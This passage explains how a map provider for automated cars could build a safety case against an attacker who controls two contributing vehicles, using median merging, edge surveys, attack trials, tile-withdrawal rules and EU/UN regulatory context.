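Suppose a car has 80 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, as in the earlier example. If its position estimate can be wrong by 30 centimetres and its steering by 15, a map error of 20 centimetres still leaves a margin of 15. If the map error is larger than claimed, the car could cross into another lane, hit a kerb or stop because the road seems too narrow.

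The provider assumes that an attacker controls two contributing vehicles and can alter all their images, LiDAR data and positions. The attacker also knows the provider's software and thresholds, but can't change the survey data, the servers or the network's weights. The safety claim covers only this attacker, so a provider worried about a dishonest employee or a backdoored network needs further evidence.

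| Stage | Evidence | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Signed recordings from nine separate vehicles | Procedural | A signed image can show a false scene |
| Alignment | Surveyed points that the software didn't use for alignment | Statistical | An edge may be wrong between the points |
| Reconstruction | A separate LiDAR survey along both edges | Statistical | The road may have changed since the survey |
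| Merging | The median of the nine reported positions | Statistical | Honest vehicles may share an error |
| Attack trials | Testers try to move an edge using two vehicles | Adversarial | Another attack may work |
| Release | A signed tile and a record of its inputs and software | Procedural | A wrong tile can have a complete record |
| Use on the road | Cars compare the tile with their own sensor data | Statistical | Sensors may miss a small or shared error |

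The number of vehicles needed depends on the assumed attacker. Suppose honest reports have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and two false reports place the edge far to the right. With five reports, the median is the rightmost of the three honest ones, which is more than 20 centimetres too far right in about 7 per cent of cases. With nine reports, this falls to about 0.04 per cent. The calculation applies to one point on the edge, and it underestimates the risk if the honest vehicles share an error.

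Checking a few random points wouldn't be enough either. If 299 independent points from the provider's maps are all within the limit, the provider can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of such points are within it. This is evidence that its mapping process works in ordinary conditions, but an attacker can choose which part of a particular tile to falsify. A false stretch 10 metres long makes up 2.5 per cent of this tile's edges. Twenty random points would miss it 60 per cent of the time, so the example includes a survey along both edges.

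The attack trials can't be interpreted in the same way as the random checks. If 50 attempts to move an edge fail, the provider still can't calculate the chance that the next attacker will succeed, because that attacker may study the defence and try something new. The trials should therefore include several kinds of attack, such as gradual shifts, roadside patterns, and false objects that are consistent across all images.

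After release, any car that finds an edge more than 50 centimetres from its mapped position reports the discrepancy and slows down. A smaller threshold would probably cause many false alarms with current live maps, since researchers count some predictions as correct when they are 1.5 metres off on average. But with the position and steering errors above, a map error between 35 and 50 centimetres could use up the whole margin without triggering a report. The provider can look for these smaller errors by averaging measurements from many cars, provided the measurement errors are largely independent between cars.

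The provider withdraws the tile when three separate vehicles report the same error. Two reports are not enough, because the assumed attacker controls two vehicles and could use them to remove a correct tile. The provider also withdraws the tile if a survey contradicts it or if fewer than nine trusted reports remain after the provider excludes a contributor. After a withdrawal, cars use an older surveyed tile if it is still valid and otherwise avoid the road.

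### Process evidence and an attacker who adapts

One objection to this approach is that compliance shows how a company works without showing whether its map can withstand an attack. A company could keep excellent records of a poisoned reconstruction. The UN drafts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as a co-chair of the group that wrote them acknowledged in a meeting report published by GlobalAutoRegs. EU certificates for safety management systems can last three years, while an attacker can change a pattern or an upload in a day.

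In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested a management system for AI that could add to this problem. The system would cover data, model development and changes to models, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Its stated advantages include avoiding AI tests for each product and new approvals for model updates. Updates would be faster, but a provider would still need attack trials to find out whether an updated network had become easier to fool.

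The existing EU rules allow some direct testing. Authorities can test any performance requirement, and they must check how the driving system responds to faults in individual units and problems with outside systems. An authority could use these powers to test a car on a closed track with a map that contains a displaced edge. The original regulation doesn't list this test, so each authority would decide whether to run it.

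Process evidence can also limit harm when prevention fails. Suppose 2,000 suitable cars a day use the false tile, each has an even chance of detecting the error, and the provider withdraws the tile ten minutes after the third report. About 20 cars, on average, would use the tile before the provider withdrew it. If the correction took 16 days, as in the Phoenix recall, about 32,000 would. Records of the tile's inputs would also let the provider find other tiles built from the attacker's uploads.

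This protection is much weaker on a road where only three suitable cars pass each day, because the third report would take about two days to arrive. It fails completely if the cars' sensors make the same mistake as the map. Legal deadlines won't necessarily speed up the response, because the EU regulation lets manufacturers wait for a yearly report to disclose most cybersecurity events that cause no serious collision. The contract and the safety case therefore need their own, much shorter deadline for withdrawing a tile.
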